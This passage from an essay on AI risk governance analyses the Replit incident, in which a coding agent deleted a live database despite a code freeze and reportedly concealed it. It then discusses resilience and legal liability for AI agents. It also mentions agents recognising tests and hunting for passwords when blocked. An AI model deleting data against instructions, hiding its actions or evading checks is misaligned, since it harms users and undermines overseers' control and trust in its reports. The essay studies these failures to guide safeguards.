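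The other diagnosis is that the agent had learned to pursue a finished app, or the appearance of one, and kept doing so despite the freeze. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent's confession is poor evidence for either diagnosis. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin had scolded the agent and asked it for a grovelling apology letter, and a model will usually supply what a user asks for. To tell the diagnoses apart, engineers would have to rerun the episode many times and vary what the agent stood to gain, as in the booking example.

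Access restriction would have made no difference under either diagnosis, because Lemkin was a legitimate customer who wanted to keep the data. The diagnosis doesn't much affect compensation either. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and promised an investigation. He did not have to establish what the agent was trying to do before paying.

The usefulness of testing depends more on the cause of the failure. Replit could have run the agent on a copy of an app, declared a freeze and returned empty results. This might well have exposed an accidental failure, but an agent with a goal might have recognised the test and so respected the freeze.

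Replit could have added human oversight by requiring approval for every deletion. If the agent was making a mistake, its own summary of the command might have given Lemkin enough information to refuse. If it was pursuing a goal, the summary might have been misleading, so separate software would have had to display the exact command and the database it would affect.

Replit's main remedy was isolation. Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and according to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own production database. An agent that works only on the development database is unlikely to damage the live one by mistake. If the agent pursues a goal, Replit also has to keep the live database's password out of its reach and watch for attempts to find it. Masad also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make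 them, which is more dependable than a written warning. SaaStr doubted that this would amount to a true freeze.

The backup that saved the data is an example of resilience. Because the deletion was an accident, it was enough that the backup existed and that Lemkin tried it. To protect against an agent that deleted data in pursuit of a goal, Replit would need to store backups where the agent could not delete them and tell customers about them directly.

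Separating the databases made sense under either diagnosis, so Replit could do it before knowing which was right. The diagnosis matters more when deciding what further protection to add, because money spent guarding passwords, logs and backups against the agent would be largely wasted if the agent only ever makes random mistakes.

### Recovering from failures nobody predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on nonproliferation and make resilience their general approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They consider AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. It may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to find faults and adapt.

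They also argue that because nobody knows which forecasts of AI are right, governments should reduce that uncertainty and prefer measures that help in many possible futures. Better backups and trained staff are useful whether the next failure comes from a bug, an attacker or a model with a goal. But drastic controls meant for a superintelligent AI could do a lot of damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

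A simple calculation shows why this appeals to people worried about complexity. If a system fails λ times a year, takes T hours to restore and does D of damage an hour, the expected damage each year is

λ × T × D

Halving the recovery time reduces total downtime as much as halving the number of failures, and it does not require anyone to know why the system fails. If a hospital's records system fails three times a year and each failure stops essential work for eight hours, the hospital loses 24 hours of that work a year. If staff practise with paper forms and can resume essential work within two hours, the loss falls to six hours, even if the system fails just as often.

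The formula assumes that T is finite. Resilience requires that people can survive and repair a failure, which is not always possible even when the failure is small. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital can replace such a tool in a day, but that does not help a patient who has already died. If a disaster destroyed the institutions responsible for recovery, nobody would be left to carry out the plan. Perrow's advice to abandon some systems was meant for dangers close to this extreme.

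Resilience also helps less when a failure spreads faster than people can respond. Slow adoption gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest once many organisations depend on the same system. Companies took years to adopt Falcon, but one update crashed millions of machines within 78 minutes. A developer that updates a widely used model could spread a fault just as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that many disasters need several steps, and that defenders can prepare at each one. That is a good reason to invest in resilience, but some disasters may still unfold too quickly for anyone to interrupt them.

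### Liability without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law can hold people responsible without deciding whether an AI system had a goal. If so, the diagnosis might not matter, at least in court. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin think AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape liability under such rules by using a program to speak for it.

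One proposal is to use objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant was thinking. Where a rule requires intent, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design, maintain and use the program would be responsible. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output, much as it would with a badly designed product. It would not need to decide whether the chatbot acted with malice.

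A negligence standard works well for the Replit deletion. A court could ask whether a reasonable company would let an experimental agent change live data without a barrier, and would not need to know why the agent deleted the data.

A court still needs evidence of how the agent tends to behave, though not of what it intended, when deciding which precautions are reasonable. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a company has already separated its databases, hiding the live password from the agent would cost $2,000 a year, and a deletion would cost $500,000. If the agent could find the password only by accident, with a chance of one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $500 and the company need not hide the password. If the agent looks for passwords whenever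 something blocks it, the chance might be one in ten. The expected loss is then $50,000, and leaving the password exposed is careless.

Ayres and Balkin often rely on what is reasonable or foreseeable, but the risks of complexity come from interactions that nobody foresaw. Courts can partly avoid this problem by requiring only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as in the case of the exploding paraffin lamp. Strict liability avoids it more fully, because the maker pays even if it took every reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would apply strict liability to AI only where the law already applies it to people, so many uses of software would remain under the weaker standard of reasonable care.

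In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think Ayres and Balkin give up on intention too early. Courts already infer intent from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while still holding people responsible. They cite experiments on whether agents keep pursuing an objective after repeated failures. Under their approach, evidence of a persistent goal could affect the outcome of a case, such as a copyright claim, where American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work if the breach is wilful. Ayres and Balkin deny that a model can breach copyright wilfully, and would ask whether people acted reasonably in designing and using it.

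Both approaches need a person or company to hold responsible. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the law has always dealt with nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may act without an identifiable human in that role. A court could then have a suitable standard of care but nobody to apply it to. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring each agent that makes payments or changes other people's systems to have a registered operator, as aircraft have registered owners.
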